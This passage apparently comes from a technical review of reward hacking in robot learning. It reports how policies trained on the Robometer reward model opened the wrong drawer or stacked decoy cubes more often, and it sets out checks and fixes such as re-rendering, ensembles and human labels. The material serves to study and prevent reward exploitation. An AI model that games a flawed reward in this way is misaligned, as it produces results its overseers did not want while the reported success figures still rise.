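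Success and wrong-object failures rose together during training, so stopping early would not have avoided the added failures while keeping the gain in success. After 10 rounds, success was up by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. The increases were 3.1 and 2.0 points after 20 rounds, 6.2 and 2.7 after 30, and 8.4 and 3.8 after 40.

### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the first starting policy and three policies from each kind of training on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They did no training on the real arm. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and they randomized the order of the policies within each round.

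| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained in simulation on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained in simulation on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On hardware, the rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher for the Robometer policies than for the completion policies, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Every Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any completion policy. The Robometer policies' gain in success is less certain, at 6.7 points with a margin of 9.2.

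This is good evidence that behaviour learned from a faulty reward carries over from simulation to a real robot. It is weaker evidence about training on the robot itself, where the camera images, the resets and the amount of practice would all differ. In an earlier hardware test that used the second starting policy, wrong-object failures also rose, from 22.5% to 37.5%, but the test had only 40 trials per policy and one training run per reward, too few to be sure.

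Whether these policies got worse overall depends on how bad a wrong-drawer failure is. Suppose a success scores 1 and a wrong-object failure scores $-c$. In simulation, Robometer training made the policy worse than its starting point if $c$ is above 0.94. On the physical arm, the threshold is 0.42. The training helped if the other drawer only holds napkins, but the starting policy was probably better if it holds glassware that falls out.

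### Why both outcomes become more common

A formula for an idealised version of the training explains most of this. Suppose the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

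Here $\tau$ is a whole episode, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces it. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies produce every episode equally often, and it grows as they differ. A small $\beta$ makes it cheap to move away. Now define a new policy by

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\right]$$

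With this definition, the quantity to maximise equals

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. Training multiplies each episode's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. IQL weights recorded actions by a similar exponential, but its $\beta$ multiplies the value instead of dividing it.

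On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The remaining failures must then have averaged about 0.18. The calculation for $1/\beta = 2$ is as follows:

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Average score | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Factor $e^{2r}$ | 3.60 | 3.39 | 1.43 |
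| Share times factor | 0.619 | 0.478 | 0.985 |
| New share | 30% | 23% | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while other failures become less common. Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but this difference has little effect because both score far above the other failures. With stronger optimization, at $1/\beta = 5$, successes would rise further to 47% of attempts and wrong-object failures to 34%, leaving 19% for other failures.

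For gentle training, the formula reduces to a simple rule:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta = 0} = \text{average reward in class } c - \text{average reward over all episodes}$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of episodes in class $c$. A class becomes more common exactly when it scores above the overall average. Wrong-object failures are 0.29 above it and other failures are 0.14 below.

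Reward varies within each class, although the worked example treats it as constant. Luo and colleagues instead weighted each of the 512 starting episodes by its own score and chose $\beta$ to match the rise in reward that training had achieved. Their calculation predicts 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over the eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-object failures may be too low because training also creates new behaviour, while reweighting only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy and doesn't solve exactly the problem this calculation assumes.

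### When success falls

As optimisation gets stronger, which episodes score highest matters more than the class averages. On episodes from the second starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.70 and successes 0.63. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes among nearly 21,000 from that policy and its trained successors, 13 were wrong-object failures.

In a smaller experiment with stronger optimization, Luo and colleagues froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. With GRPO, an algorithm that compares episodes in small groups, the selector settled on the sequences with the highest scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 test episodes, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

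Researchers who count successes would notice this kind of collapse. The gentler training of the full policy causes more trouble in practice because the success rate keeps improving.

Luo and colleagues trained 20 such selectors on the drawer task and a stacking task, using either Robometer or LIV as the reward. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them, but in none of the six trained with LIV on the drawer task.

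### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by making predictions for a second simulated task before they trained on it, a stronger test than fitting results they already had. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or a slightly different red, stood nearby.

The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It chose a cube mostly by its position, so a stack of the decoy usually took the place of a stack of the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of those two outcomes, and the overall average doesn't matter. With the near-red decoy, Robometer's average scores were:

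| Cube stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A cube's position affects the score more than whether it is the target. When the target is in the first position, stacking it scores 0.55 and stacking the decoy scores 0.67, so training should favour the decoy. When the cubes swap places, stacking the target scores 0.73 and stacking the decoy scores 0.52, so training should favour the target.

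The third prediction was that training with both decoys in turn, with the target in the first position, would push the policy towards that position in every episode. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, and those scores would affect the policy's choice with either decoy because it chose a position in much the same way whatever the decoy's colour.

| Placement | Predicted increase in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before training | After training |
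|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held, with at least three training runs for each. In the two placements without an increase, the robot's success rate reached 84% or more. Training on the true outcome removed the decoy stacks in all three placements, so the 69% is due to Robometer. The same reward model and two cubes gave opposite results depending on where the cubes stood. In the third placement, practising with a decoy that Robometer could recognise also stopped the robot from stacking the decoy that Robometer could barely distinguish.

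The predictions depended on knowing how the policy chose. If the formula had been applied separately to each decoy colour, it would have predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall with the near-red decoy in the third placement, but the share rose by 52 points. The method requires someone to work out which outcomes replace each other, which could be hard when a robot has more than two cubes to choose from.

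### How an average hides the fault

A researcher checking Robometer on the drawer task before training would have found it fairly accurate. Its AUROC on the first starting policy's episodes was 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

That figure mixes two comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, so wrong-object failures make up a share $\lambda = 72/424 = 0.17$. The overall value is the weighted average

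$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}} = 0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Most failures are attempts that achieve little, and Robometer easily distinguishes these from successes. It does little better than chance at distinguishing wrong-object failures from successes. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

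The average also depends on the mix of failures, which training changes. After Robometer training, wrong-object failures made up about a third of all failures. With that mix and the same two component values, the average would fall from 0.85 to about 0.79 without any change to the reward model.

Luo and colleagues located the fault by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When they gave Robometer the instruction to pick up a cup, the scores for all kinds of drawer episode fell to about 0.01 or 0.02. When the instruction named the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, while those in which it had mainly opened the top one scored 0.60. Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from a different task, but not the correct drawer from the wrong one. RoboReward 8B had the same fault, although both models' training data included videos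 paired with the wrong instruction.

### Does accuracy predict learning?

Lee and colleagues concluded from their correlation of 0.83 that a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes helps predict how well a policy will learn from the model. The CriticHack study measured something different, which may explain why its results seem to contradict this conclusion.

Lee and colleagues compared one network at different stages of training, including before any reward training, and measured its error on the same simulated tasks that the policies then had to learn. Liang and colleagues report a similar pattern in two other simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, where policies learned faster with the versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better.

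These experiments support the claim that a less accurate version of a reward model usually produces a less successful policy. They compare versions of the same model, whose errors probably shrink together as training goes on, so they are less useful for choosing between two finished models with different weaknesses. They also measure only the policy's success, which rose in the drawer experiments too. A reward model with a high AUROC that raises the success rate by ten points is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding.

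CriticHack supports a narrower claim about wrong-object failures. In the five selector runs that used Robometer on the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that the increase in these failures had a correlation of 0.80 with how far they scored above the average, but only 0.10 with how well Robometer separated them from successes. Five runs are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the formula also predicts that the first will be higher, since a wrong-object failure mostly replaces an attempt that achieves nothing.

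## Testing a reward model before use and correcting it

Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning that training would make wrong-drawer failures more common, but its scores on the starting policy's episodes did. In the CriticHack study, Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that anyone can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of test scenes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
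3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean reward of the episodes they compete with. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of episode, so the check compares the average reward for wrong-object failures with the average for all episodes. It flags Robometer because those averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

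In the stacking task, decoy stacks compete with target stacks. The check flags the placement with the target first and a near-red decoy, where decoy stacks scored 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, and training did make decoy stacks far more common there. After the cubes swapped places, decoy stacks scored 0.52, below the target's 0.73 but above the average of 0.34 over all episodes. Comparing them with that average would have raised a false alarm, because training removed the decoy stacks.

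The check was correct for all nine sets of training runs, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. It takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If a person needs ten seconds to label each video, labeling for the check takes 20 to 85 minutes.

The researchers also applied the check to videos from the physical Franka arm. Over 120 trials of the starting policy, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. Only ten trials were wrong-object failures, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The check therefore works on real images, though nobody trained a policy on the arm to test its prediction.

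The test's main limit is that someone has to name the failure in advance. A person who sorts episodes only into successes and failures will never compute the average reward for episodes involving the wrong drawer. The starting policy also has to produce the failure. If it does so in 1% of episodes, a test of 120 episodes has about a 30% chance of containing no example.

A reward model that fails the check needs correcting, and rewording the question isn't enough. Luo and colleagues tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". Successes averaged −0.07 and wrong-object failures +0.02, so opening the wrong drawer scored higher than opening the right one. Rescoring the same videos with several wordings of the correct instruction is still an easy extra test, since *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* found that rewards were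 unstable when the wording changed.

### Inventing behaviour for a person to judge

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a way to find errors that nobody has thought of. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model to predict what happens after each action, using recordings of random behaviour. It then searches for an imaginary episode $\tau$ that the reward model would score highly:

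$$\max_\tau\;\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $p(\tau)$ is the prediction model's probability for the episode, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the episode has to be. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on these labels. If the reward model has a serious false positive, the search is likely to find it, because the search looks for high scores just as a policy in training would. Singh and colleagues also asked people about high-scoring images, but their robot had to reach those states first.

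ReQueST also generates episodes that the reward model scores very low, that differ from earlier ones, or on which several reward models disagree. In a simple navigation task, training episodes started far from a trap and test episodes started near it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one. Methods that could get labels only for states they had reached never learned about the trap, and their policies never reached the goal in the test.

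Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on this navigation task, on a car-racing game and on handwritten digits, but not on a robot arm. A program answered in place of a person. For manipulation, the method would need a model that predicts contact well, and a person would have to make sense of the imagined video. If the video shows a drawer sliding open without anyone touching it, the right label is unclear. The best value of $\lambda$ also varied between tasks. Navigation needed unrealistic episodes, while car racing went best with realistic ones.

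### Putting the other drawers back

The wrong drawer earns a high score because the images show a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues removed the wrong drawer's movement from the images. After each simulated episode, they restored the simulator's state for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores, returned every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. They left the robot and the middle drawer, which the instruction names, where they were. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction.

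The new frames of a wrong-drawer episode show the arm moving in front of an unchanged cabinet. The average score of such episodes fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successful episodes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The re-rendered reward therefore passes the check.

The table counts outcomes before and after training. Where there were three runs, it gives the lowest and highest count.

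| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Stacking, 128 episodes** | | |
| Before training | 24 | 26 |
| Re-rendered, three runs | 102–106 | 0 |
| Rendered again without the reset, three runs | 1–29 | 47–91 |
| **Drawer, 512 episodes** | | |
| Before training | 88 | 72 |
| Re-rendered, three runs | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Rendered again without the reset, one run | 145 | 133 |
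| Zero if another drawer moved, one run | 25 | 29 |

To control for the rendering itself, the runs without the reset used a second picture of the unchanged scene. Wrong-object failures still rose, so the improvement comes from putting the objects back. The last row tests a simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object has moved more than a millimetre. It fails because the starting policy nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

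On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's ordinary score. Success rates were about equal, at 18.3% and 17.5%. The difference in wrong-drawer failures is about 13 points, with a margin of 10 points either way. The policies trained with the re-rendered reward were tested after the others instead of alternating with them, so a change in the setup could have contributed to the difference.

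The method needs a simulator that stores the position of every object, but it needs no outcome labels. In the drawer task, such a simulator can also calculate whether the right drawer is open, and training on that signal worked equally well. Re-rendering is therefore most useful for tasks where success is hard to write as a rule, such as laying a table neatly.

The reset can't correct every error either. If the robot handles the right object badly, the bad result stays in the picture, where the reward model can still misjudge it. Some tasks also require moving an object that the instruction doesn't name, such as a cupboard door in front of a requested cup. Resetting the door would produce an image of an arm reaching through it.

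### Comparing a movement with a predicted success

*Dream2Reward* scores a robot by comparing its last half-second of movement with the movement predicted for a successful robot, and it needs no simulator. A progress model, by contrast, can give a high score to a robot that has stalled close to the goal.

A fixed network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers. From four earlier images and the instruction, a second network predicts the list for a successful robot half a second later. Let $v$ be the predicted change and $u$ the change that occurred. The reward combines their directions and sizes:

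$$a = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad m = \exp\left(-\left|\ln\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}\right|\right),\qquad r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1-m)$$

The value $a$ is 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The value $m$ is the smaller size divided by the larger, so moving half as far as expected gives the same $m$ as moving twice as far.

| Movement compared with the prediction | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
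|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same direction, half or double the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Same direction, a tenth of the size | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

Besides successful robot episodes, the prediction network trains on videos of people handling objects.

The first hardware test used 400 recorded episodes from four tasks, including putting a cucumber on a plate and opening a bag to insert a package. Dream2Reward's average score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. The test is easier than it appears because a reward model could do well by recognising the smoother movements of a human operator. People controlled the robot in 200 of the 234 successes, while a policy controlled it in all 166 failures.

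The second test is more useful because it measures what a policy learned. The researchers trained a policy on 50 demonstrations per task and recorded 50 of its own attempts. Each reward model labelled all 100 episodes, and a value function trained on those labels then guided the policy's actions. Every method had 50 trials per task:

| Method | Successes in 200 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
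| Cloning, without guidance | 34 | 17% |
| Guided by Robo-Dopamine's rewards | 45 | 22.5% |
| Guided by Robometer's rewards | 56 | 28% |
| Guided by Dream2Reward's rewards | 69 | 34.5% |

The improvement over cloning is too large to be due to chance. The lead over Robometer is less certain, since two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The comparison also doesn't include a policy guided by plain success labels, so it doesn't show that these tasks need a learned reward.

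The researchers tested directly for reward exploitation in simulation, where a policy learned from scratch to close a microwave. They selected the 20% of its saved checkpoints with the highest model reward. These checkpoints succeeded every time with Dream2Reward as the reward model, but almost never with Robo-Dopamine. The test did not include Robometer.

It is also unclear whether Dream2Reward would detect that a robot had opened the wrong drawer. Its scores fell when the researchers paired a successful video with the wrong instruction, which is encouraging, but Robometer also gave drawer videos very low scores when the instruction was to pick up a cup. Dream2Reward bases its prediction on the last few images, so if the gripper is already pulling the upper drawer, the network may predict that the gripper will keep pulling.

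### Showing the reward model better failures

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Lee and colleagues created failure examples by changing the instruction, but their model still confused one drawer with another, so it probably needs examples with similar objects in the same scene.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) creates such examples by editing successful videos. In some edits, the robot handles a different object, closes its gripper on nothing or fails to let go. Other edits add a distracting object, change the background or hide part of the view, which shouldn't affect the score. A frame 60% of the way through a success gets a progress label of 0.6 in the original and the harmless edits, and −0.6 in the failed version. The label therefore keeps falling as the robot continues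 with the wrong object, whereas a model that recognises only the action would raise its score.

A real robot using this reward model succeeded in 71 of 80 insertions, one of the better hardware results for a corrected reward. The model also uses the history of the episode and a picture of the goal, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the edited failures. The test had only one part to insert, so it wouldn't reveal confusion between objects.

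*DenseReward* (2026) also trains on synthetic failures. In a simulated test, the reward model scored 28 possible movements at each step, and the robot made the one with the highest score. The test measured how close the gripper came to a can, a cup or a lemon. DenseReward did better than RoboReward and VLAC, but approaching an object is the part of the task where existing models make the fewest serious mistakes.

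Real failures may be worth collecting. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) describes giving the GVL reward model videos of real robot failures with a reward for each moment. Accuracy rose by about 10% even on the hardest tasks, which were using tools and pouring liquid. In one case, the examples led GVL to lower its score when the robot dropped a wiper, which it had not done without them. The result is about scoring videos, and someone still has to label the failures moment by moment.

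### Lowering the reward where models disagree

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task, often with different parts of the data. If the models disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so it is safer not to reward the policy for reaching that image. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025), a study of image generation, sets the reward to the models' average score, or to zero if the standard deviation of their scores exceeds a threshold.

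Suppose three models score a gripper that is blocking the camera at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so a threshold of 0.2 would reduce the reward to zero. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula for language models that lowers the reward gradually:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

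The expectation is over the models' scores. A very large $\beta$ gives a result close to their average, and a very small one gives a result close to the lowest score. For the three scores above, $\beta = 1$ gives 0.53 and $\beta = 0.2$ gives 0.31. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly reduces rewards in proportion to their uncertainty, including uncertainty about what people prefer.

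Ensembles don't help when their models share an error. On the drawer task, Robometer scored successes and wrong-object failures almost alike, and RoboReward gave both 0.95. An ensemble of the two would have rewarded opening the wrong drawer, with little disagreement between the models. The same problem occurred in unfamiliar states with Xu and Denil's simulated walking robot. Ensembles also multiply the computation required, which is considerable when a single score takes half a second. They are probably most useful for choosing which episodes a person should look at.

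### Measuring outcomes separately from the reward

The reward can't be used to detect its own errors during training, so someone has to count outcomes by another method and count wrong-object failures separately. On the drawer task, it also helps to count every episode in which the wrong drawer opened, because some of these officially count as successes. A person can do this from videos of occasional test runs. Cabi and colleagues found their reward model's errors by watching policies run on the arm.

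Automatic checks would take less work, but they need the right sensors. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied false successes on two simulated two-arm tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi moved the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts failed for physical reasons, then kept 500 episodes per task that the robot's own simple check had accepted. According to the simulator's record, 48% of the cube episodes and 32% of the peg episodes had actually failed.

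One detector used only joint speeds, and the other used only the position and size of the object in the final camera image. Each was tested on 150 new episodes per task:

| Task and detector | False successes found | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, joint sensors | 97% | 98% |
| Cube, camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg, joint sensors | 65% | 81% |
| Peg, camera | 94% | 99% |

If a laboratory removed every peg episode that the joint-sensor detector rejected, about 17% of the remaining "successes" would still be failures. If it used the camera instead, about 3% would be.

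The joint-sensor results are optimistic. In the first part of the cube task, the average speed measure was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The detector could use this tiny difference because the simulator's sensors had no noise. On a real arm, noise would hide it. The program controlling the arms also knew the true position of the peg and steered towards it, so the arm's movement revealed how far the peg had been displaced. Bedi treats the joint-sensor results as upper limits. The camera also had ideal conditions, with clean images and an object that software could find by its colour.

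The best sensor depends on the failure. A camera is better for checking a peg that looks almost seated, but the Franka arm's joint sensors would probably be enough to detect that the arm went to the wrong drawer, since the drawers are at different heights. That check takes almost no effort once somebody knows to look for the failure.

### When a person should give the reward

For a short training run, a person is often the better source of reward, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments on the WidowX arm. Their shortest runs lasted 85 episodes, which take about 15 minutes to label at ten seconds each, and someone often has to be there to reset the scene anyway. At the same rate, the 5,040 episodes of a CriticHack training run would take 14 hours, and labelling every step of an old archive by hand isn't feasible.

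Human labels are also better when similar objects are within reach or a mistake would have serious consequences, as long as the person can see the result clearly. A person judging from camera images can be misled by the camera's limited view, as happened with the hand held in front of the lens.

A few hundred labels can also train a classifier for the task. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled drawer episodes, including some from policies that had already learned from a faulty reward. These are the average changes after training their second starting policy further in simulation:

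| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer's score times the classifier's | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Robometer added nothing once the classifier was available. The classifier works only for this task, and the labels came from the simulator, so they contained no human mistakes. But a person could produce 384 labels in little more than an hour.

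A learned reward can still help when success is rare and the robot needs credit for partial progress. Xu and colleagues add their progress estimate $\Phi$ to a separate task reward in a form that limits the damage from errors:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

The robot receives a bonus when estimated progress rises and loses it when progress falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Progress starts at zero and the method resets it to zero when the episode ends, so the total is zero. A robot that opens the wrong drawer may receive a bonus along the way, but it loses that bonus when the episode ends. The task reward alone therefore determines which behaviour is best, so it has to come from a source that can tell the drawers apart, such as a person pressing a key.
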